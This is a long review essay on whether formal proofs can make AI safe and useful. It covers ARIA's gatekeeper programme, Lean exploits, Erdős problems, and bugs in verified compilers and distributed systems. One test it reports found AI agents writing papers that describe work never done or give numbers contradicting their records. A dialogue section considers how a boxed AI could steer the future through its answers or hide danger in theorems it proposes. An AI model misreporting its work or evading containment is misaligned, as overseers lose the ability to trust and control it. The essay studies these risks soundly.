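Omohundro argues that if a system really guarantees a property, a proof of this exists, and that writing the proof down has many benefits where practical. He says critics get this backwards when they take him to mean that formal methods can find the rules for any safety property people might want. The argument goes back to *Provably safe systems*, which relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if there is no proof that a machine is safe,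 it is unsafe in some situation that fits the axioms, and Tegmark and Omohundro warn that a powerful AI may well find that situation.

This works if the axioms describe the machine completely, as they can for a small program. For a physical machine, the axioms may allow an unsafe situation that can't happen in the world. If nobody had measured the spring's stiffness, there would be no proof that the weight misses the wall, even though it would. A missing proof can mean that the machine is dangerous or that the description is poor, and the theorem doesn't show how to improve the description.

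### A public programme to try it

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding a practical attempt since mid-2024. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, started the programme as its director. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should only be deployed through a "gatekeeper", a system that releases an AI's output once a verifier has approved it.

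The plan included a team that would develop specialised AI to use the programme's modelling and proof tools. In 2025 ARIA cancelled that part and moved its £18 million to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities he needed would probably be developed without ARIA's money. He had also thought it more likely than not that no team would pass the next selection round.

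The goal of a gatekeeper also changed. By May 2026 Ammann, who had become programme director, thought timely international agreement on a gatekeeper was less likely, and the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems once communicated over dedicated wires but now often use the internet. A firewall inspects traffic that is already digital, so the model has to include much less of the world than it would for a synthesizer.

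This doesn't show that the critics were right about modelling. ARIA's stated reasons were the speed of AI progress, the threat of cyberattacks and the faster feedback that software provides. Still, the programme has moved towards problems closer to closed formal questions, and the harder ones remain untested. The 2026 thesis reports that work on tools is fully funded and some money for applications is unallocated, but it describes no finished application. Its evidence that verified components can withstand attack comes from an earlier American military programme, whose software held up against hired attackers, even on a manned helicopter. ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027.

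The thesis still lists energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials as later targets, and aims for applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Ammann also acknowledges some of the critics' points, writing that as proofs become easier, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The thesis's open problems include how to show that a proof refers to the system in front of the user. For models of the climate, epidemics and the economy, she suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. A proof could then show that the parts of an epidemic model don't contradict each other, but the number of deaths the model predicts could still be wrong.

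## The case that most of the value lies in finding the question

Somebody has to come up with a question before anyone can describe the relevant parts of the world in it or check an answer. In Arbital's dialogue on the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that finding the question is most of the work in his own field. "Zermelo-Fraenkel" refers to the standard axioms of set theory, from which almost all ordinary mathematics follows.

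Alice, one of the two speakers, wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Each time Bob finds a way for it to do harm, she gives something up. She puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, runs it inside three layers of simulation, tells it nothing about humans and limits its answers to a few bits. She still wants to ask which of two policies is better, but Bob replies that a hostile AI could steer the future with its answer. She ends up with a machine that tries to prove theorems that people chose in advance. A verifier turns each proof into a 0 or a 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier.

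Bob agrees that this might work, but he can't see what it would be good for. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. Bob answers that research at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the mathematics of AI alignment, doesn't depend on it. By the time MIRI's researchers know exactly which theorem they want, they almost always know whether it is true. When they don't, it takes them about a week to find out. Bob says that if they had owned the machine from the start, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but theirs would be ahead by "maybe a week or a month".

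Alice's last idea is to let the machine suggest theorems, for example about a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors of its own kind and trust them. Bob thinks this would remove the safety, because the AI could hide something dangerous in the theory it proposes.

Arbital's argument has four premises:

1. The oracle is safe only if people choose each statement themselves and see nothing but the verdict.
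2. An oracle of this kind saves researchers time only when they have an exact statement and don't know whether it is true.
3. MIRI's researchers are seldom in that position, because most of their work is thinking up the statements.
4. If the AI thinks up the statements, people no longer choose them, and the oracle is no longer safe.

So a safe oracle would hardly speed up MIRI's research, and an oracle that did speed it up would not be safe.

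The conclusion follows, but the third premise is one man's estimate for one young field that still lacked definitions of its main ideas. To see what it implies elsewhere, it helps to use Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies to AI progress. If an oracle does a share p of a field's work s times faster, the whole field speeds up by a factor of

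1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If proofs take 5% of researchers' time, even an instant prover makes the field only about 1.05 times as fast. At 50% it makes the field twice as fast, and at 90% ten times as fast. The dialogue therefore leaves open how much other fields would gain, though Bob expects some to gain decades. A reader points out in a comment that the box is roughly equivalent to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a long list of conditions. Chip designers already use SAT solvers routinely, so they evidently have exact questions to ask.

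The dialogue also treats thinking up theorems and proving them as separate jobs, but an instant prover would speed up part of what Bob counts as thinking, because researchers could test every draft of a definition. For example, someone specifying a sorting program could ask whether a program that ignores its input meets the specification, and a "yes" would show that the specification is missing a clause. However, this only finds faults that somebody thinks to ask about.

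### Older arguments about proving programs correct

Computer scientists had a similar dispute decades earlier. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that program verification, the attempt to prove programs correct, would fail. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, restated it and used the result, rather than because of a chain of logical steps. An 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. In a more recent case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results in topology and exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's mistake. A third group's proof then supported the Americans.

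De Millo and colleagues argued that nobody would give a program's proof this kind of attention. They imagined a 20,000-line proof for a 300-line program, which they said no one would ever read. They also thought fully automatic verifiers were out of the question. This part of their case has held up poorly, because software now checks far longer proofs line by line.

Their points about specifications hold up better. What people want from a program starts out informal and the program is formal, so getting from one to the other must involve an informal step that no proof covers. Specifications of real systems are also long, and some change daily or hourly. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill and one for downhill. But the payroll program has to contain those rates anyway, so the example shows only that a specification can be tedious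 to write, not that it is impossible to write.

De Millo and colleagues add that a proof that a program meets its specification is worth something only if people derived the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, programmers revise the program to fit the specification or the specification to fit the program. If the same AI writes both, it may make the same mistake in each, and the proof will still succeed.

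Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, replied in a letter to the journal. In a later note on that *Letter to the Editor*, he says the three made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions about verification. In his view, they made readers choose between sensible engineering that ignores verification and an unrealistic version of verification that only its most naive supporters advocated, though he concedes that there were quite a few such supporters.

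### The Moon over Greenland

On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had detected its own signals reflected off the rising Moon.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that a proof would probably not have prevented this, because the designers hadn't thought of the Moon and so would have had no reason to put it in a specification. A program and its specification use the same model of the world. A proof shows that the program and specification agree, but not that the model resembles the world. Smith wanted his colleagues to call this agreement "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

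Even a specification for arithmetic can go wrong in this way. Smith imagines a program that must take a number C and return A and B with A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification. If the programmer adds that neither A nor B may be 1, the program can return −1 and −14. Requiring whole numbers greater than 1 rules out both answers, but then a prime such as 13 has no answer, so the specification must also define what the program should do in that case.

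This gets much harder with physical objects. Smith's next example is a contract for a refrigerator that keeps its inside between 3 and 6 °C, uses at most 200 watts, costs less than $100 to make and holds half a cubic metre. It allows a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton or fires projectiles when someone opens the door. The contract may also be too strict, since a customer who puts a running toaster inside could complain that the temperature is wrong. People reading a contract use common sense to fill such gaps, but a checker applies only the rules it has.

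However, Smith considers warehouse stock and the flight paths of approaching aircraft fairly easy to model, compared with negotiations or anything else that depends on people's intentions. His argument therefore supports expecting large losses in some subjects and small ones in others. He also values attempts at proof, because they force people to spell out their model and often reveal bugs. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, a reply to Smith, shares his concern about such failures and notes that people learned of some of the subtler ones only through experience.

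Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety, goes further in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If so, proving that programs meet their requirements would prevent very few accidents. But software also fails when attackers break in, often through programming errors such as writing past the end of a block of memory, and a specification can forbid those errors without describing the outside world.

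### Can a proof be about a program at all?

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not about how a program will perform, because a program is part of a physical process. A completely reliable guarantee of its performance, he wrote, was "not even a theoretical possibility". Paulson (2025) restates the argument in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*: the program sits in the memory of a real computer, so a property proved in the abstract may fail when the program runs.

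A hostile letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification*, objected that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, takes a few lines to refute the claim that verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and every program provably meets a specification that is always true. But meeting such a specification guarantees nothing about the machine. In an online exchange, Fetzer wrote that he had consistently accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

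Once both sides give up the absolute guarantee, the remaining concern is that hardware is part of the trusted base and sometimes breaks. Running the same check on several machines reduces this risk, since a random fault is unlikely to affect all of them. Extra copies would not solve Smith's problem, because every copy of the early-warning program would have mistaken the Moon for missiles.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

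In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A program can score every attempt at a verifiable task, so an AI agent can try many changes and keep those that raise the score. In open-ended work, the agent first has to decide what would count as progress.

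Their evidence includes a test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, one agent had to find a precise way to control a chatbot's personality and the other to design a fault detector for a type of neural network. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the underlying AI model, plus computing time for experiments.

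The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small or artificial data sets, and spent less than half of the $3,000. When automated reviewers criticized a draft, the agents added caveats instead of changing course.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some experts told Huxiu's source that tighter controls around the model would solve part of the problem, but repeating one task with a different model and different software produced nearly all the same failures. A single round of tests also can't show that a gap is growing. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave one research task to 12 models spanning three years and found a steady trend that a pass-or-fail grade would have hidden.

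The test doesn't show that AI is bad at finding questions either, because people supplied them. The directions the agents proposed closely resembled those of the human authors. The agents lacked judgment about which evidence would settle the matter, whereas a closed formal question states what that evidence is. This supports the view that much of the difficulty lies in turning a question in ordinary words into one a checker could use.

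Having a score is not always enough for AI to match human researchers, though. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The improvement was exactly measurable, but the best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain.

Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested something in between. Scientists at American national laboratories proposed follow-ups to their own work and listed conditions that any good paper on them would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Of the papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. People therefore badly need a checker for open-ended research, but a list of necessary conditions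 is only a partial one, since a paper could meet them all and still be of little use.

### Where the three views part

Three groups disagree on five points: people who would confine AI to formal questions, people who would include a description of the world in the questions, and people who think finding the question is the hard part.

They disagree about whether a formal statement captures what people meant. Fischer and azsantosk need it to do so for a few valuable questions, while Tegmark and Omohundro need it to do so for the rules that govern every dangerous machine. Smith expects most specifications about the world to leave out something important.

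They also disagree about how much damage comes from programs and machines that break rules someone could have written down, and how much comes from bad rules. Proofs could prevent a great deal of damage if most of it comes from broken rules, but much less if most of it comes from bad ones.

Many questions contain a proxy for the real goal, and the three camps disagree about whether proxies stay accurate when a solver searches for high scores. A strong solver looks for the highest-scoring answers, which may be where the proxy is least accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to avoid this with cautious models and fixed limits on risk, but that works only if the models include whatever the solver might exploit.

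People also dispute whether an aim can be agreed on at all. Smith describes a public that wants peace, a president who takes this to mean a strong defence, and so on down to a technician whose program must tell two volts from four. The technician can succeed without bringing peace any closer. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally let the public decide how much risk to accept, but in what planners call wicked problems, people don't even agree on what the problem is.

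Finally, they disagree about whether AI can write the formal statements. If it can, Bob's shortage of theorems disappears, and so does much of the argument that little value survives. But an AI that chooses the statements gains the influence that Alice designed her box to prevent, unless people find it much easier to check a statement than to write one.

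## Do mathematical proofs answer the questions that were meant?

Mathematical problems should lose the least value when stated formally, because a theorem needs no measurements and no model of the world. But people can still write down the wrong question. The problems of Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician, give some idea of how often that happens. He posed problems all his life, many of them only a sentence or two long. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, which listed 1,179 in early 2026.

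In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind gave the 700 problems then marked "open" to Aletheia, an AI system for mathematical research. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia checked its own work in ordinary language, without a proof assistant, and proposed 212 solutions. Mathematicians could mark 200 of them right or wrong. The other 12 were too ambiguous to mark, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended.

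| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős didn't mean | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and for the question he meant | 13 | 6.5% |

About four in five of the correct solutions (50 of 63) did not answer the intended question, often because they solved a trivial misreading of it. Of the 13 that did, eight were for problems that already had solutions in the literature, and the team's experts thought that none of the other five results would make a research paper by itself.

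### How fifty correct solutions missed

Most of the misses came from ambiguous conventions. Bloom's site explains how it uses technical terms, but Aletheia didn't have those explanations and often picked another standard meaning. For example, "convolution" can mean additive or Dirichlet convolution, and a question can be hard with one meaning and easy with the other. Both combine two sequences f and g into a new sequence whose n-th term is a sum of products f(a)g(b). The sum covers all pairs with a + b = n in additive convolution and all pairs with a × b = n in Dirichlet convolution. If every term of both sequences is 1, the sixth term is 5 for additive convolution (1 + 5, 2 + 4, 3 + 3, 4 + 2, 5 + 1) and 4 for Dirichlet convolution (1 × 6, 2 × 3, 3 × 2, 6 × 1).

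Writing the question in Lean removes this ambiguity because the writer has to choose a definition. The remaining misses came from flawed statements, on the website or in Erdős's own papers, in which a copying error or a missing condition made the problem too easy. A faithful translation into Lean would keep these flaws. Feng and colleagues don't count the two causes separately, but formal statements would probably have prevented most of the 50 misses, if whoever wrote the statements knew the site's conventions.

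Problem 75 shows how hard a flawed statement can be to notice. It concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines, coloured so that joined points always differ. The question is whether there is a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours (the smallest infinity beyond that of the whole numbers) even though, for any ε > 0, every sufficiently large finite piece with n points contains more than n^(1−ε) points with no lines between them.

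Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem gives a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours, although any piece of it with n points needs at most log₂(log₂ n) + 3. For 65,536 points, that is 7 colours. The most common colour must then cover at least 65,536 / 7 points, which is more than 9,000, and no two of them are joined because joined points always have different colours. The number of colours grows so slowly that n divided by the number of colours exceeds n^(1−ε) once n is large enough.

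The solution is correct and not trivial, and the website had copied the problem accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. The team learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper, though he had stated it correctly in two others. Another model at Google DeepMind solved a stronger version of the question, and in that work Feng and colleagues identify the missing condition, that the graph should have only ℵ₁ points. The model's graph had 2 to the power ℵ₁, which is more. In an earlier case, problem 124, a trivial solution had revealed the flaw, but nothing about the answer to problem 75 looked wrong.

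### Requiring a proof in Lean

Bloom later helped build a test that deals with these losses in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 conjectures that Bloom selected from 652 problems still open in August 2026. Bloom chose only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. To solve one, an AI system must prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean.

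Bloom also took care over the formal statements. Fifty came from a public library of formal conjectures. An AI pipeline translated the other 18, and Bloom compared each translation with the original problem. Where a problem allowed several readings, he picked the one that best captured its "spirit", usually the hardest. One problem asks for the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that any two points at distance 1 have different colours. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so this problem became three conjectures.

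An earlier, less selective project had an AI agent work through 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The agent resolved nine statements, which belonged to seven problems, and all nine proofs were valid. But Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven problems as unambiguously solved. In one of the other three, the word "density" has three possible readings. The agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, and the third remains open.

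Other tests of AI on open problems require an object that a program can check, such as a graph or a polynomial. Adamczewski and Bloom give several reasons for requiring proofs instead. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, so there is no such object to find. Where there is one, someone has to write a checker for each problem, and in July 2026 the makers of one collection removed two problems whose checkers were too unreliable. Some checkers also accept strong numerical evidence. If the object doesn't exist, no answer can pass, and the makers of the same collection think this may be true of 10–40% of its problems. Christiano had the same difficulty with "no" answers. A formal proof can settle a conjecture either way, unless Lean's axioms are too weak to prove or refute it.

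Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, or 3%. The four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, resolved none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five, and all attempts together cost more than $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. The low scores from August are therefore better evidence of what models could do with $300 at the time than of which problems AI could solve.

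### What Lean cannot yet state

A conjecture qualifies for the test only if people can state it with Mathlib's definitions or a few short additions. Mathlib has more than 100,000 definitions, according to Hales, and Erdős's problems suit it well because most are about whole numbers, graphs and points in the plane. Other fields fit Mathlib less well. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. Experts have to read those lines before anyone can say that a Lean proof settles the conjecture.

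The company Axiom Math has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is evidence against a faulty definition that omits a real group from the list, since the theorem would then be false, but it is not evidence against a definition that is too broad.

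AI could write the missing definitions quickly, and one project announced in September 2026 aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the aim but worry about rushing it. They write that the work will probably do lasting damage if it is done poorly.

Readers also have to check that a formal theorem matches the advertised one. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, and by Xena's count, 290 theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, so anyone misled by the words "checked in Lean" would have made a wrong assumption of their own.

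The test has no way to score some achievements. If an AI system showed that one of the 68 conjectures implies the Collatz conjecture, mathematicians would often consider the question closed, but the system would score nothing. The test also can't score a good new question. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". Yudkowsky makes the same point about alignment research in his dialogue about a provability oracle.

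### A short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean appeared to accept. Anthropic's proof had taken 13 million lines. The short proof was a joke with a serious purpose, and the company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains how it worked.

Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definitions, or it can run compiled code, which is much faster, and accept the result without checking it. Trail of Bits found a text-handling function for which the two methods gave different results. Suppose the function has to return the single character at an extremely distant position in the text "a truly marvelous proof". Under the logical definition, the result is empty text because there is no character at that position, but the compiled code returned the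 whole phrase. Lean could therefore prove that the same text was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction it could prove any statement.

The problem was not in Lean's kernel. A proof that relies on compiled code carries an extra axiom, which Lean shows to anyone who checks the proof's axioms. FrontierMath Erdős allows only Lean's three standard axioms, so it would have rejected this proof. Lean's developers merged a partial fix about three hours after the problem was reported and fixed the rest within five days.

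The bug behind July's false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture was more serious because it was in the kernel itself. FrontierMath Erdős relies on a program called Comparator, which checks that a submission proves exactly the given statement and then reruns the proof through the kernel. According to Lean's release note, the bug could let a false proof past Comparator too.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) argues that the episode also discredits independent checkers. Its author knew of no case where one had caught a false proof that the main kernel accepted, and the checker nanoda had accepted this one too. But the copy of nanoda used was a week old. Lean's creator, de Moura, points out in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that nanoda's developers had already fixed the error the proof exploited, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected it.

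*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean has come with four additional kernels since October. They include con-leche, one of the two checkers with correctness proofs that later accepted the Riemann proof. Claude wrote both con-leche and its correctness proof. The official kernel checked the correctness proof, so con-leche is not fully independent of the kernel it is meant to back up. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also cause mistakes. Con-leche's designer therefore had AI translate it into the programming language Rust, which has a different compiler, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same method.

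According to *Riemann con leche* (2026), that designer, Breitner, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. This is reassuring for mathematicians who use today's agents, but Christiano's box would have to hold an AI that does look for such bugs.

### What a correct answer is worth

Even a correct proof of the right statement can disappoint people who wanted to learn from it. Levent Alpöge released his claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, as Lean code without a readable paper. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

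The bare fact that the hypothesis is true is already useful. It gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld worked out an explicit limit on the assumption that the hypothesis holds. For any x of at least 2,657, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than

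√x · ln x / (8π)

The number of primes up to 10¹⁰⁰ has 98 digits, and the estimate gets roughly the first 46 right. People can now rely on this limit without knowing how Alpöge's proof works.

The same is true of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's October release proved, with a formal version in Lean. Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that for many optimization problems, the conjecture makes even slightly better approximations than the standard ones NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. For example, a fast method from the 1990s for splitting a network into two groups guarantees about 87.8% of the largest possible number of links between them. Earlier researchers had shown that if the conjecture is true, a fast method with a better guarantee would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible.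 They can stop looking for such a method, whether or not they have read the proof.

On September 11, 2026, before either proof appeared, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao and others, September 2026), a declaration against treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accept that AI can now solve major problems but say that AI companies' push to do so harms mathematics. They see solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Another Fields medallist, Peter Scholze, had said much the same in June about the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), in an article by Universiteit Leiden (2026).

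Solving problems was a good proxy for what mathematicians care about as long as people did it, because whoever found a proof had to understand it and could teach it to others. A machine can produce a proof without teaching anyone, and no checker can test whether a reader has understood why a theorem is true. The declaration is therefore right that a list of solved problems no longer measures what mathematicians care about. But machine proofs aren't necessarily beyond understanding. theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a complaint that even experts found the October papers hard to read, but one reader asked Claude for a better-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and got one.

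The five Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra solved also vary widely in this respect. Bloom thinks it will take people some time to properly understand the hardest proof, but he calls another "surprisingly short and elegant". That proof settles a conjecture that Erdős and Vera Sós made in 1962. A tree is a connected network without loops. The conjecture is that any network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points (for k up to n). The proof takes every possible order of the n points and, for each order, counts the points linked to the first. If the network has m links, these counts add up to 2m × (n − 1)!. An inductive argument shows that if some tree with k points is missing, the sum is at most (k − 2) × n!. Dividing both by 2 × (n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a network with more links contains every tree with k points.

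A proof can also establish more than was asked. Another of the five problems starts with n different whole numbers and concerns the number of primes that divide the sum of at least one pair. Erdős and Pál Turán had shown that this count is at least a constant times log n, and Erdős later asked whether it grows faster than log n. GPT-6 Astra found three proofs that it does. They show that the count is at least a constant times n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2), and the last bound is far stronger than the others. If the AI had been in Christiano's one-bit box, people would have received the same "yes" each time and never learned about the stronger result.

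### Weaknesses in cryptography

In cryptography the answer alone can matter a great deal, because designers have made the security of messages and payments depend on mathematical problems being hard. A faster way to solve one of these problems affects the world directly, without anyone having to build a model first.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers used a Claude model to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) points out that the HAWK result is easier for others to check, because anyone can run the attack on a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it produces valid signatures. The AES result is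 a subtler gain in speed. A Lean proof could help verify it, but experts would still have to check that the theorem was formulated correctly.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said that newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were not affected. Before publishing any of the mathematics, both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards, to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the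 same switch, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

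## Where do formally verified programs still fail?

A formally verified program has a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification, but it also has to run on a real computer and interact with disks, networks and users.

CompCert, a compiler for most of the programming language C, is one of the best-known formally verified programs. A compiler translates human-written code into processor instructions. It also rearranges the code to make it run faster, and many compilers make mistakes at that stage. CompCert's theorem is that any translation it produces does only what the original program allows. The proof assumes that its formal descriptions of C and of the processor are accurate, and in 2011 it left out much of the front end, the part that first reads the C code. A compiler that refused to translate anything would also satisfy the theorem, just as an empty list satisfies a sorting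 specification that requires only that the output be in order.

Proofs like this used to take years. A team finished the proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, in 2009 after about 20 person-years of work on roughly 8,700 lines of C. The proof assumed that the compiler would translate the C code correctly.

### Testing a verified compiler

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) showed how risky it was to assume that compilers are correct. They wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with exactly one correct result. If a program gives different results when built with two compilers, at least one of the compilers is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

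CompCert also produced wrong code. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that is always 0 or 1. The result should have been true, but the compiled code returned false. CompCert had used an unsigned comparison, which reads the 32 bits that store −1 as 4,294,967,295. This bug and five others like it were in the unverified front end. Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

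Two more bugs came from the description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the requirement that a certain number fit into 16 bits. CompCert produced −44,432, but a signed 16-bit number can't be lower than −32,768. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into binary code, rejected the number, so the faulty code would never have run.

Of the 79 bugs that Yang and colleagues reported in GCC, a widely used compiler, 49 were in the "middle end", which does most of the rearranging. They found no middle-end bugs in CompCert. By early 2011 they had tested its newest version for about six years of processor time without finding any wrong code. That is strong evidence that the proof worked, although Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, text strings or several other common features of C.

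### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of its data on several servers so that the service can continue when one crashes. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent, and such protocols are notoriously hard to program correctly.

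| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Specifications | 2 | Nothing forbade carrying out the same request twice |
| Tools around the proof checker | 3 | A tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| Protocols | 0 | |

Most of the bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about the network or the disk. Chapar, for example, is meant to ensure that nobody sees an effect without its cause. Its proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them. Suppose Alice stores "NA" under some name and then replaces it with "Request". Bob reads the request and stores a reply. If the network then delivers Alice's first message again, the server restores "NA", and Carol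 sees Bob's reply but not the request that prompted it.

One of the 11 bugs crashed code generated from a verified program. A function in Verdi lists the entries that a slow server has missed, calling itself again for each entry. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory. The proof did not cover how much memory the function would need, much as a specification for sorting might leave out the time limit.

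The gap in IronFleet's specification was harder to see because the program ignored repeated requests, as most users would expect. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that it executed them instead, and the changed program still passed verification. If the network then repeated a request to add 1 to a counter, the counter would go up by 2. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness did not require the program to ignore repeated requests, and they added a comment to the code saying so.

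Fonseca and colleagues automated this way of testing a specification with a tool that makes random changes to the code. The tool needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average to rediscover the gap, depending on which part of IronFleet they set it to change.

The worst bug in the tools affected IronFleet's build program, which runs the prover on each file. If the prover crashed, the build program could report that a program was fully verified even if it contained a false assertion. The prover did crash, because its developers had packaged a 64-bit version with 32-bit libraries.

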